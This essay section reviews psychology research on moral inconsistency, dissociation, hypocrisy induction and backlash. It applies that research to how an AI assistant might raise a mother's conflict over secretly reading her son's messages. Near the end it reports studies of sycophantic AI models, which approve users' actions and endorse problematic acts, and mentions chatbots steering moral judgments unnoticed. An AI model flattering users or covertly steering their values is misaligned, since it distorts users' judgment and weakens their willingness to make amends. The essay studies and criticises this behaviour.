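Wanting to look consistent limits how much people can rationalize. Aarhus University's *New publication from Lotte Thomsen in Cognition* introduces a 2021 paper by Nikolai Eftedal and Lotte Thomsen on how people judge restrictions on free speech. Earlier research had found that people defend speech more readily when they agree with it. Eftedal and Thomsen wanted to know whether people openly think that some opinions deserve more freedom than others, or like to believe that the content of an opinion doesn't affect their judgment.

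In two of Eftedal and Thomsen's six studies, participants judged two versions of the same scenario that differed only in the political direction of the speech. Their first judgment followed their politics, and their second stayed consistent with the first even though this went against their politics. In two further studies, people broadly supported equal speech rights for both sides of contested issues, even when asked purely in the abstract. Eftedal and Thomsen conclude that many people apply principles selectively but try to hide this from others, and perhaps from themselves.

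This gives some support to pointing out inconsistencies. A person who has to judge both cases finds it harder to use one standard for herself and another for everyone else. If the assistant asked the mother whether it would be acceptable for the boy's father to secretly read her messages with her son, her answer could limit what she then says about her own plan.

The order of the cases matters, though, because participants who first judged a case that favoured their own side carried that judgment over to the other side. A mother who has already argued that parents may read everything might grant the father the same right to avoid contradicting herself. She would then pass the first test for rationalization with a reason she had just invented. An assistant would do better to raise the comparison before she defends her plan, but this may be impossible if her request is the first sign of a conflict.

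It is also unclear how strong the effect would be with a chatbot. Luptakova and colleagues connect their findings with the idea that reasoning about moral consistency is a social device that works best when people interact with others. The mother may care much less about looking inconsistent to a program than to a friend. Eftedal and Thomsen also found, in their last study, that the need to be consistent weakened substantially when people judged speech widely seen as too extreme. A mother who believes her son is in serious danger may likewise feel that ordinary privacy rules no longer apply, and see no inconsistency to explain.

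## Dissociation: keeping both views apart

People who dissociate never think about the two commitments together, so they don't have to come up with a reason, as people who rationalize do. If the mother in the phone example just goes back to asking about the settings, the assistant has no explanation to test.

She may not have connected the two views before, just as Sommer and Lombrozo's participants had not connected their beliefs about whales. Or she may be keeping them apart because she would rather not compare them. It is hard to tell which until someone mentions the connection. One reminder will probably be enough if she had only overlooked it, but if she was avoiding it, she may agree politely and need the same reminder next week.

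### The meat paradox

The best-studied example of dissociation is eating meat. Most people eat it, and many of them don't want animals to suffer, a conflict psychologists call the *meat paradox*. Bastian and Loughnan (2017), in *Resolving the Meat-Paradox*, describe how people who eat meat often feel uncomfortable when something connects their food with an animal's death. Much of the research on this conflict is intended to get people to eat less meat, so eating less is its measure of success. But someone who thinks it over and decides that eating animals is acceptable has also stopped dissociating.

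One way to avoid the discomfort is to keep the meat separate from the animal. *Food for Thought* (Buttlar, Rothe and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in which people saw a roast pig with or without its head, or read a menu that said "pork" and "beef" or "pig" and "cow". People who saw the headless pig or read the usual names felt less disgust at the meat and less empathy for the animal, and were less inclined to choose a vegetarian dish. Butchers and menu writers had already done most of the separating for them, without arguing that eating pigs is fine.

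Another way is *strategic ignorance*, avoiding information one expects to be unwelcome. Faunalytics' *Leveraging Cognitive Dissonance To Reduce Meat Consumption* summarises a Dutch survey of 725 meat-eaters. Frequent meat-eaters who cared about animal welfare tended to avoid information about it. Occasional meat-eaters were more likely to look it up, and then chose a vegetarian option more often. The mother could similarly avoid asking herself how her son would feel if he found out, or avoid reading about how teenagers react to secret monitoring.

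When neither method works, people often turn to *moral disengagement*, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people avoid the self-condemnation that would normally restrain them. Meat-eaters may say that farm animals don't feel much, or that eating meat is natural, normal, necessary and nice. Since these are reasons, much moral disengagement is rationalization. A person may both rationalize and dissociate, defending herself when someone challenges her and then going back to not thinking about it.

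*The 'me' in meat* (Leach, Sutton and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments that fit this account. In one, meat-eaters thought a cow had a less sophisticated mind if they believed it was going to slaughter than if they believed it would live out its life on the farm. In the other, people who had just eaten beef jerky reported less moral concern for cows than people who had just eaten nuts. Leach and colleagues point out that these people weren't necessarily protecting their self-image. The jerky eaters might have inferred from what they had just eaten that they couldn't care very much about cows.

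If people disengage to protect their self-image, they should be more willing to admit a problem when they feel secure about themselves. Leach and colleagues tested this with *self-affirmation*, an exercise in which people reflect on a value that matters to them but is unrelated to the threat. British meat-eaters ranked ten values, such as creativity and a sense of humour. Some then wrote about a time when their top value had been important to them, while others wrote about why their lowest-ranked value might matter to someone else.

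In the first two experiments, with 244 and 247 people, those who had affirmed themselves rated eating meat about 0.4 points more morally wrong on a seven-point scale. The effect did not appear in a third, preregistered experiment with 719 people. Together, the experiments provide only weak evidence that self-affirmation changes people's moral view of eating meat, and no evidence that it changes what they believe about animals' minds.

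This matters for an assistant that hopes to soften its remark with praise. The scientists in Bruton and colleagues' study wrote about the standard they were about to apply. Under self-affirmation theory, the assistant would instead praise something unrelated, such as the mother's sense of humour. That would be an odd way to begin a message about phone settings, and the larger experiment suggests it wouldn't help.

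### Making the connection

Horne, Rottman and Lawrence (2021), in *Can coherence-based interventions change dogged moral beliefs about meat-eating?*, tried to connect the two commitments with memes that pointed out the moral similarities between pigs and dogs. They wanted to know whether an approach that had worked on abstract principles, as in the transplant experiment, would also work on everyday beliefs that can affect routine behavior. Memes suit dissociation because, like other side-by-side comparisons, they let people see a similarity they haven't had to think about. A reader could still respond by caring more about pigs or by deciding that her feelings about dogs are sentimental.

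Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Process of Moralization*, followed people over time to find out who comes to see eating meat as a moral issue. In one study, students took a semester-long university course that dealt with animal suffering, and in two others participants watched a series of videos. People were more likely to start seeing eating meat as a moral issue if they felt emotions such as guilt or disgust, or if they connected it with a moral principle they already held, which Feinberg and colleagues call *moral piggybacking*. For example, a woman who has always thought cruelty wrong might realise that her objection applies to eating meat.

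Feinberg and colleagues think that enjoyment of meat, pressure to conform and the wish to reduce dissonance pull people back towards their old view. In their model, each reminder resumes this process where the last one left off, so a remark that seems to achieve nothing could still make the next one more effective. It could also make the next one less effective if the person got better at dismissing such remarks.

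Buttlar and colleagues tested the effect of conversations between animal rights activists and passers-by in a German shopping street. Activists held laptops that showed animals on farms and in slaughterhouses. When a passer-by stopped to watch, another activist asked whether they had seen such footage before, how it made them feel and whether they knew a solution, then answered their objections to eating less meat. Some passers-by filled in a questionnaire before this conversation and others after it, so comparing the two groups shows what the conversation added to the videos.

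The first study had 80 participants and the second had 100. All the scales ran from 0 to 100. In the first study, people who had talked to an activist rated meat less positively (40 versus 54) and more negatively (52 versus 39). In the second, they attributed more emotions to animals (82 versus 75) and felt more torn about eating meat (52 versus 39). They agreed only slightly less that eating meat is nice, necessary, normal and natural (37 versus 41), a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers estimated that willingness to change one's diet was about 12 points higher after the conversation in the first study and 14 points higher in the second.

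These people had chosen to stop, and they filled in the questionnaire just after talking to someone who plainly hoped they would change. Anyone who walked off annoyed presumably did not fill it in. Buttlar and colleagues measured willingness only once and did not measure what people ate. Still, people changed their beliefs about animals' feelings more than they gave up their justifications for eating meat. An assistant might achieve more by helping the mother think about how her son would feel than by refuting her excuses.

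### Changed minds and unchanged meals

A person can change her belief without intending to act on it, or intend to act and then not do so. In the research on meat, many interventions that change beliefs or intentions don't change behavior.

*Interventions and Animal Consumption* reports a laboratory study and a field study with college undergraduates. The field study compared classes that covered animal ethics with classes that didn't. The teaching generally made students more knowledgeable about farm animals and less inclined to justify eating them, but it had no measurable direct effect on how much meat and other animal food they said they ate.

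Intentions can be just as misleading. In *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*, Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021) tested a 20-minute film in three randomized experiments. The film changed viewers' intentions a great deal but not their eating. Mathur and colleagues recommend hiding the purpose of such studies from participants to reduce experimenter demand. The 12 and 14 points in the German street studies could likewise correspond to little change in what people eat.

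Studies that recorded purchases have found more encouraging results. May and Kumar (2022), in *Harnessing Moral Psychology to Reduce Meat Consumption*, describe an experiment at the University of California, Riverside, in which students in introductory philosophy classes studied an argument either for vegetarianism or for giving to charity. The argument for vegetarianism was that it is wrong to cause animals severe and unnecessary harm, that eating meat from factory farms typically does so, and that eating such meat is therefore typically wrong. Students who studied it bought slightly fewer meat products in the dining hall over the following weeks. They may have eaten meat elsewhere, but the change in what they bought outlasted the class.

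The largest effect on conduct came from posters in a zoo restaurant that asked, "Do you consider animal welfare to be important?" During this second Dutch study, which Faunalytics summarises, the restaurant sold 1,883 burgers over 29 days. The vegetarian share was almost twice as high with these posters as with no poster or with one saying that the vegetarian burgers were animal-friendly and cost the same as the others.

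Zoo visitors probably already had animals on their minds, and we don't know what they ate the next day. But the question came just as they were choosing, and they could act on it at no extra cost. Viewers of the documentary had to remember their intentions through many later meals. The mother also asks for help with the phone just before she acts. This is a reason to mention the conflict then, if at all, and to suggest something else she could do that evening.

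### Preaching and then remembering

In *hypocrisy induction*, people first argue publicly for a standard they accept, then recall times when they failed to meet it. The idea is that people who have just defended a standard can no longer keep it apart from their own behaviour.

The psychologist Elliot Aronson and colleagues reported an experiment of this kind in 1991. Some students gave a speech on camera about the importance of condoms and then had to think about their own failures to use them. Others did only one of these things, or neither. Those who did both, the hypocrisy group, had the strongest intention to use condoms in future. In 1994, Jeff Stone, Aronson and others repeated the procedure and gave participants a chance to buy condoms at the end. More people bought them in the hypocrisy group than in the other groups. Three months later, the hypocrisy groups in both experiments reported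 slightly more condom use than the others, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

Eitel and Friend (1999), in *Reducing Denial and Sexual Risk Behaviors in College Students*, blame the small size of those follow-ups, with only 11 to 14 people per group. They ran a larger version with 150 sexually active undergraduates. One group went through hypocrisy induction, another learned how risky their own behaviour was compared with other students', and a control group only answered the questions. Everyone could then use part of their payment to buy condoms for ten cents each, with nobody else in the room.

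| Average result | Hypocrisy induction | Comparison with other students | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future sex in which they planned to use condoms | 93% | 84% | 84% |
| Score for denying their own risk | 39.1 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| Condoms bought | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Change in reported sexual risk after two months, in standard deviations | −0.76 | +0.26 | +0.27 |

The hypocrisy group had stronger intentions but did not buy more condoms. Eitel and Friend suggest that this was because they offered only one brand, whereas Stone and colleagues had offered fourteen. Two months later, the hypocrisy group reported much less risky behaviour than the others, although that analysis covered only about 95 of the 150 students. The reports are also hard to interpret, because someone who has told a camera that everyone should use condoms has an extra reason not to admit over the phone that she doesn't.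 A questionnaire that measures how far people give socially approved answers showed no link with the results, which makes such misreporting less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Priolo, Pelt and colleagues (2019) later combined 29 published and nine unpublished studies in *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* and found that the procedure increased both intentions and the behaviour itself. Too few of the studies had measured discomfort to show whether dissonance was the cause. People could change after only recalling their failures, without first arguing for the standard.

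In *Does the First Step of the Induced-Hypocrisy Paradigm Really Matter?*, Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at the step in which people argue for the standard. The effect was moderate in 16 studies that made the standard very prominent, and weak or undetectable in 19 that didn't. The two groups of studies may have differed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that reminding people of their lapses works better when they also have the standard clearly in mind.

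The theory behind all this warrants some caution. In induced compliance, another classic dissonance procedure, people argue for a view they don't hold and are supposed to move towards it. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis and Sleegers, 2024) reported the largest attempt to replicate that effect across laboratories, and it failed. Hypocrisy induction could still work, because it asks people to defend what they already believe. We would learn more from replicating it on the same scale than from another average of existing studies.

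An assistant could accidentally reproduce hypocrisy induction. If the mother's sentence about private messages came from a complaint to her employer, she has already argued for the standard in writing, and the assistant would only have to remind her of it and then mention her plan. The condom researchers chose a standard that their participants had good reason to follow, but the mother's rule may be too strict, and the procedure would still push her towards it. The more vividly the assistant reminds her of what she wrote about her employer, the less free she may feel to decide that a different rule applies to parents.

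### When keeping views apart is reasonable

Thinking about a conflict is not much use to someone who can't do anything about it. A hospital patient might believe eating meat is wrong but have no other food he can digest. If he thinks about slaughterhouses at every meal, he will be miserable and no animal will be better off. He could reasonably put the question out of his mind until he goes home.

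May and Kumar discuss the more common case of poor people in "food deserts", where buying cheap meat is arguably necessary. They add that even these people may be able to cut down gradually. Setting a conflict aside is risky because it is convenient to believe "there's nothing I can do", and a person who never looks at the conflict won't notice when that stops being true.

People might also think they can't act on the conflict because one shopper makes no difference to a farm. May and Kumar accept that philosophers dispute whether a single person's refusal to buy meat has any effect. They reply that people influence what others eat, so their combined choices change demand. They add that supporting a cruel practice may be wrong even if it would continue without one's money. Someone who has never thought about the question may be dissociating, but someone who has considered these replies and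 still disagrees isn't.

A fair test of a reasonable delay is whether the person could say what she has set aside and when she would come back to it. The patient could easily say both. So could the mother, if she believed a stranger was on his way to meet her son and wanted to find out where before thinking about privacy. On an ordinary evening she has less excuse for putting privacy off, because she can ask her son to show her the messages, talk to his father or wait a day. To respect a reasonable delay, an assistant could mention the conflict briefly and only once.

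### What everyone else is doing

May and Kumar think that looking only at the individual's mind, as this section has so far, leaves out half the explanation. They argue that many people who keep eating meat after hearing the case against it are unconvinced, or were convinced for a while and then began to doubt, rather than weak-willed. They attribute this partly to motivated reasoning and partly to *social proof*, taking what other people do as evidence of what is right. They quote the philosopher James Rachels, who suspected that people generally don't respond to ethical appeals "unless they see others around them also responding".

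*A Meaty Problem*, a philosophy thesis, similarly argues that avoiding information about meat, or defending eating it with reasons that don't fit one's other beliefs, works only if most people accept such behaviour. In a family where everyone eats chicken, nobody has to explain why chickens are different from the family dog. If one cousin comes back from university with questions about it, the others need an answer.

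Experiments on hypocrisy give this a little support. In *When combining injunctive and descriptive norms strengthens the hypocrisy effect*, a study of 80 people, participants' intention to act against discrimination was higher when the procedure drew on both what people think one should do and what people actually do. The study measured intentions, which may not lead to action, as Mathur's viewers showed.

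May and Kumar conclude that lasting moral change needs "socially embedded reasoning". They still think arguments can have some effect, since the students in California bought less meat after studying one. They also think motives don't always spoil reasoning. A juror who wants to go home may skim the evidence, but the defendant's mother, who wants her son to be innocent, may check every detail. Similarly, fear for her son could make the mother in the phone example look more carefully at what is happening to him.

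Social proof can also keep people attached to a bad view, as May and Kumar accept. If all the parents she knows secretly read their children's messages, she will probably stop thinking about the assistant's remark by the next time she sees them. Their behaviour is some evidence that parents face dangers her rule didn't cover, but they may also have copied one another without thinking about it. An assistant talks only to her and can't change what her friends do, but it could suggest that she ask one of them how they decided, or ask her son's father what he thinks, so that someone else who knows the boy is also considering the question.

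## Backlash, and how the manner of speaking affects it

The mother might reply to the assistant, "Don't lecture me about my own son." She could mean that she is now more convinced that it's acceptable to read his messages, that she feels pushed around, or that she thinks less of the assistant. People call all of these backlash, but they are different reactions and each needs its own evidence.

*Hardening* is holding the challenged view more strongly. To show it, researchers have to measure the view before and after a challenge and compare the change with that of unchallenged people, since moral ratings shift a good deal on their own. *Reactance* is the urge to win back a freedom that seems under threat. A good way to test for it is to give people the same advice with more or less pressure and ask how angry and pressured they feel. *Derogation* is putting down whoever raised the issue, which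 researchers can measure by asking people to rate the speaker. Any of these can happen without the others, so the mother could find the assistant insufferable and still leave the phone alone.

Hardening isn't always a bad sign. The remark might lead her to think carefully about what parents owe a sixteen-year-old and become more convinced that she should look. Her rating would rise just as it would if annoyance had made her more stubborn.

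### The backfire effect

In 2010, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it did. They called this the *backfire effect*. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) looked for it in five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues. They chose polarized issues, where the effect seemed most likely, and found no correction that produced it. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved conservatives' beliefs on 83% of issues, liberals' on 85% and moderates' on 96%.

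The effect did appear on one of the first 36 issues they tested, again Iraq's weapons, and it depended on how they phrased the correction, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2016). Nyhan himself concluded in a 2021 review that corrections usually make beliefs somewhat more accurate, though the improvement often fades.

These results only partly carry over to moral challenges. A correction gives people a fact they lacked, whereas an assistant that points out an inconsistency mostly reminds the user of things she already knows. A moral challenge also threatens her picture of herself. In *Changing Ethically Troublesome Behavior*, Bastian notes that asking people to eat less meat for their health implies that they are less healthy than they would like to be, but asking for the animals' sake implies that they are less ethical than they think. He argues that people committed to a behaviour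 may respond by playing down its harm and becoming more committed to it. In one experiment he cites, people who imagined that they had cheated agreed with more excuses for cheating than people who imagined someone else cheating.

People in that experiment made excuses, which is a weaker reaction than holding a view more strongly because someone challenged it. Studies that did challenge moral views mostly found that people held them less strongly afterwards. Horne and colleagues' participants lost confidence in their principle, and the German passers-by became more critical of meat after talking to activists. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgment after reading counterarguments written by an AI. So moral views, too, seem to harden only rarely when challenged. But the averages may hide a minority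 whose views did harden, and people had less at stake in most of these studies than the mother has in her son's safety.

### Expecting to be judged

People sometimes turn against a person who has not criticised them. Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, asked 47 meat-eating students for three words that came to mind about vegetarians, and 47% gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". The students also guessed how vegetarians would rate people's morality on a scale from −3 to 3. On average, they expected vegetarians to rate other vegetarians at 2.02 and meat-eaters at −0.87. The wider the gap a student expected, the more negative the student's words tended to be (r = −0.52).

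A second study tested whether expecting to be judged leads meat-eaters to disparage vegetarians. Half of 255 meat-eating students first considered how vegetarians would judge them and then rated vegetarians on traits such as kindness and intelligence. The other half rated vegetarians first. Those who had thought about being judged gave worse ratings, but only by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale.

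The same students defended eating meat slightly less than the others did (4.92 versus 5.15 on a seven-point scale). The difference was statistically significant only after Minson and Monin adjusted for how each student had rated vegetarians. They tentatively suggest that students who had already "shot the messenger" felt less need to attack the message. If so, derogation can reduce hardening. De Groeve, Bleys and Hudders (2022), in *Ideological resistance to veg\*n advocacy*, similarly argue that open resistance may hide private agreement, which often shows in behaviour only later. Their argument is a theory drawn from other research, but it is a reason not to treat an angry reply as proof that a remark failed.

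People also expect more reproach than they would get. In a follow-up survey of 67 people, meat-eaters expected vegetarians to rate meat-eaters' morality at −1.14, but the vegetarians' actual average rating was −0.33. The mother may likewise feel accused when no one is accusing her.

Timing may also matter. Minson and Monin describe an earlier experiment by Monin and two colleagues in which people had to pick a burglar from a line-up where the only Black man was the obvious culprit. Observers liked a participant who refused and called the task offensive more than one who accused the man, but people who had already accused him themselves disliked the one who refused. The mother has not read the messages yet, so a remark now does not condemn anything she has done, whereas the same remark next week, after she has read them, would.

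### Orders and suggestions

Reactance depends heavily on wording. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, asked 158 people to imagine that they had made a resolution and were about to break it. In one scenario, they had high blood pressure and had decided to eat healthily, but planned to have fast food. Other scenarios involved money, sleep, flying or saving water.

A chatbot then corrected them in one of three styles. The direct version gave an order, such as "You should not eat a burger, fries, and coke." The polite version asked whether they had considered a healthier meal. In the third, the chatbot pretended to let its disapproval slip out and then rephrased it. Participants rated their reactions from 1 to 7:

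| Average rating | Direct | Polite | Pretended slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Feeling that the message threatened their freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

The pretended slip made people about as angry as the order did, so hinting at disapproval seems no safer than stating it. But even the order left most people fairly calm, perhaps because they were only imagining the situation. Some found the polite chatbot boring, and a remark that bores the mother may not get her to think. Cox and colleagues measured how persuasive the messages seemed, not what people went on to do.

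An assistant can be direct without provoking reactance. Cox and colleagues cite earlier work by Carpenter and Pascual, who found that a direct request followed by a reminder that people were free to refuse got more compliance and felt less threatening than either a plain direct request or a polite one. An assistant could therefore describe the conflict plainly and add that the decision is the user's.

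### Letting people describe the conflict themselves

Counsellors who work with heavy drinkers have long faced a similar problem. Their clients often care about things their drinking damages, and often resent being told so. In *motivational interviewing*, a method the psychologist William Miller first described in 1983, the counsellor helps the client put the conflict into words. A father might say he would do anything for his daughter and, a few minutes later, that he missed her school play because he was drunk. The counsellor repeats both remarks and asks the father what he makes of them.

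According to NREPP's *Motivational Interviewing*, a summary from a US registry of treatment programmes, counsellors using this method also ask permission before giving information or advice, and treat a client's resistance as a signal to change their own approach. An assistant could easily copy either practice.

The idea that a counsellor's manner matters came partly from an unexpected finding. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* describes how Miller trained nine counsellors to treat problem drinkers, and three supervisors ranked them by how much empathy they showed. The rankings predicted two-thirds of the variation in clients' drinking six months later (r = 0.82). But nine counsellors is a very small sample, and the more empathic ones may also have been better in other ways.

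In *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993) randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to a two-session check-up with a confrontational counsellor, the same check-up with a client-centred one, or a waiting list. Drinking fell by 57% within six weeks, and the reduction lasted a year. Clients resisted the confrontational style more, and those who resisted more did worse a year later.

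Yet the two styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking. With about 14 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The more a therapist confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later (r = 0.65), but the confrontation may not have caused the drinking. Miller and colleagues randomly assigned the style, not the amount of confrontation each client received, so therapists might have confronted some clients more because they drank heavily and denied it.

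Larger bodies of research have since supported motivational interviewing. The Society of Clinical Psychology's *Motivational Interviewing, Motivational Enhancement Therapy (MET), and MET plus CBT* rates it as having "strong research support" for people who misuse several substances, and recommends it particularly for clients who are reluctant or defensive. The rating covers the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the gentle manner contributes.

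The method also steers people towards a particular change. A counsellor knows that the client should probably drink less, but an assistant doesn't know whether the mother should give up her plan or her rule. If it used all its questions to steer her towards leaving the phone alone, it would be using techniques that lower resistance to push her towards an answer it had chosen. This would be a problem even if questions turn out to respect her autonomy better than statements do.

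### Conversations on the doorstep

The largest experiments on a non-judgmental manner come from political canvassing. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three, in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 US voters. In the first, which was about unauthorized immigrants, one group of voters heard arguments and answers to common misconceptions. A second group heard the same things but also exchanged stories with the canvasser, who asked about a time when someone had shown them compassion. The canvasser passed no judgment on anything they said, however hostile. A third group had a brief chat about something else.

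The full conversation made voters' attitudes more favourable by 0.08 standard deviations, averaged over surveys up to about four and a half months later. If you picked one person at random from this group and one from the group that chatted about something else, the first would be more favourable about 52% of the time. The 0.08 average includes people who ended the conversation almost immediately; for those who got past the opening, the effect was about 0.12. Arguments alone neither persuaded people nor hardened their views, with an effect of 0.02 that was indistinguishable from zero.

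The full conversations lasted 11 minutes on average and the shorter ones 5, so the extra time might have made the difference. Kalla and Broockman reply that longer conversations were no more effective in their second experiment. The effect of the non-judgmental manner is harder to separate from that of the stories, because voters got both or neither.

The approach worked again in two experiments on attitudes to transgender people. The effect was 0.08 in person, whether voters told their own stories or watched other people's on video, and 0.04 by phone. An earlier study of 501 people had found 0.16, so the effect was smaller in the larger samples. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) then tested different uses of stories separately, and its results favoured "perspective-getting", or hearing about the other group's experiences. If hearing about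 experiences is what changes minds, the mother might learn more from how a teenager felt when he found out that his parents had read his messages than from the most tactful description of her inconsistency.

### When the disagreement comes from an AI

*Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) is the most useful study for separating what people think from how they feel. In two preregistered experiments, 1,035 US adults wrote down their view on whichever of four political issues, such as gun regulation, they felt most strongly about. A chatbot then argued against that view, either bluntly or while acknowledging the person's view, hedging its own claims and asking questions. A control group chatted with the bot about firefighters instead.

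People who talked to the blunt chatbot became less extreme by 0.28 standard deviations compared with the control group, and those who talked to the receptive one by 0.27. These figures combine both experiments, because the first alone showed no clear difference between the groups. The chatbot's manner made almost no difference to people's positions, but those who had talked to the receptive chatbot felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them, were readier to admit the limits of their own knowledge, and were more willing to talk to the chatbot again.

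Other studies show a similar split. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of a chatbot. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement and to disagree respectfully when it had grounds to. People rated their trust in it at 3.73 out of 5, against 4.26 for the ordinary version, and also rated it lower for respect and satisfaction. They changed their opinions about as often with either version, in just over a third of discussions. Their opinions became more extreme in 19% of discussions with the version told to disagree and 28% with the ordinary one. This is the opposite of what we would expect if disagreement hardened opinions, although Naveed and Fain did not test the difference.

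They also point out that their instructions may have changed the chatbot's warmth as well as how often it disagreed, so people may have disliked its tone. People still talked to it for as long as they talked to the others. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) likewise found that participants had less trust in a chatbot that opposed their views than in the alternatives, but shifted their opinions more after talking to it. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) found that people who defended their own side against an AI's counterarguments softened their position, whereas people in earlier classroom debates with each other had become more entrenched.

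Evidence is mixed on whether people accept criticism more easily from a machine because they don't fear its opinion of them. In four preregistered studies of 2,061 people, *How AI Sources Can Increase Openness to Opposing Views* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) found that participants were more receptive to opposing messages from an AI than from a human, and thought the AI less biased and less intent on persuading them. But in conversations about conspiracy theories, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) found that the AI was just as effective when people thought it was a human expert, and *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026) concluded that chatbots succeed despite seeming to be AI, not because of it. An assistant therefore can't count on the mother taking its remarks less personally than a friend's.

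How often an AI gives advice also seems to affect whether people accept it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) compared an AI that always gave advice with one that sometimes held back. Users with high perceived expertise became less willing to accept advice from the AI that always gave it, and holding back reduced this decline. Reactance to repeated disagreement doesn't seem to explain the decline, because acceptance fell further among users who had encountered fewer disagreements. The mother is the expert on her son, so she might listen more to an assistant that seldom comments.

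None of these experiments had an AI point out that a user's own moral views conflicted. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people found a chatbot that steered their moral judgments as likable as one that didn't, but they had not noticed the steering, whereas users would notice an AI pointing out a conflict in their views. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) comes closer, since one of its chatbots politely took the view that users had behaved wrongly in disputes from their own lives. But that chatbot gave its own view of their conduct and did not compare two things they had said.

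### Three ways to tell her

The assistant could accuse the mother of hypocrisy: "You said reading people's private messages is always wrong, and now you want to do it to your own son. That's hypocritical." She might still change her mind, since people in Hruschka and Appel's experiments changed their views even when addressed bluntly. But she would probably feel angry and think less of the assistant, and calling her hypocritical would not help her son. The accusation would also be false if the school had called her about a stranger.

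A question like "How does this fit with what you wrote about private messages?" sounds gentler. It lets her explain, and she may know something the assistant doesn't. But she has to answer before she gets any help, and someone who expects to be judged may hear the accusation anyway. The wording can also suggest an answer. "What makes your son's case different?" implies that something does, which can encourage her to rationalize.

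A neutral comparison puts her earlier statement next to what she is now considering, without drawing a conclusion: "Earlier you wrote that reading someone's private messages without consent is always wrong. Doing this would mean reading your son's without his consent. You may see a difference between the two, and it's your decision." It doesn't tell her what to do or judge her character. In *Fallible but improvable*, seeing two cases together accounted for most of the effect, and asking people about their consistency added little. She could easily skim past the comparison, as people may with the polite chatbot's bland suggestions. But if the assistant has misunderstood her, she can ignore it without having to defend herself, which she couldn't do with the accusation or the question.

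## How assistants already change users' moral views

An assistant that never mentions the mother's conflict can still influence her, because ordinary replies can change what people think is right. Some do this by approving of what the user has done or plans to do, and others by giving moral arguments.

### When the assistant agrees

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (preprint October 2025, published in *Science* in March 2026) found that eleven models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. When the models were given 2,000 disputes from a Reddit forum that had judged the poster to be in the wrong each time, they sided with the poster 51% of the time.

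They also endorsed 47% of a set of problematic acts, such as lying about when one sent some documents. That figure excludes replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the act, which made up more than three-quarters of a typical model's replies. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined with each generation of models but has not disappeared.

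An assistant can be sycophantic even while contradicting the user. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies "You did what's right for you", it rejects her claim and tells her what she probably hoped to hear.

Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the US tested the effects of such approval. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, over eight rounds of chat. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's conduct either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for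 example by apologising.

| Effect of the agreeing AI, compared with the disagreeing one | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, first experiment (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, second experiment (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those the model had disagreed with, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had agreed with. Yet participants rated the agreeing model's replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again. They called the two models "objective" or "fair" about equally often.

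These differences don't show how much agreement alone affects people, because the comparison was with an AI that disapproved. Part of the gap could come from people losing confidence after being told they were wrong. In the live chats, the disapproving model also had to treat every user's conduct as unjustified, even when the user had done nothing wrong. Some people who felt less need to apologise after talking to the agreeing model may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes are better evidence that agreement distorts judgment, because a crowd had already found the person at fault.

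The researchers had no neutral condition because, they explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. If that holds for the phone example, silence is a weak form of agreement, and a mother whose assistant only asks which phone her son has may reasonably conclude that it has no objection. It is uncertain how often people would read a reply this way. Annotators who checked the labels on models' replies for the preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* could reliably tell open approval from open disapproval, but not implied approval from neutrality.

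A cooler tone would probably not help. In the first experiment, a warm, chatty style had no more effect on people's judgments than a machine-like one. In the second, believing that the reply came from an AI rather than a person made no difference to those judgments, although participants trusted the AI less. Leaving out the other person's point of view may matter more than tone. The agreeing replies were less likely to mention it, which could be why people became less willing to make amends. The researchers did not test this directly. If they are right, an assistant could avoid some of the harm of agreeing with the mother by mentioning how her son might feel.

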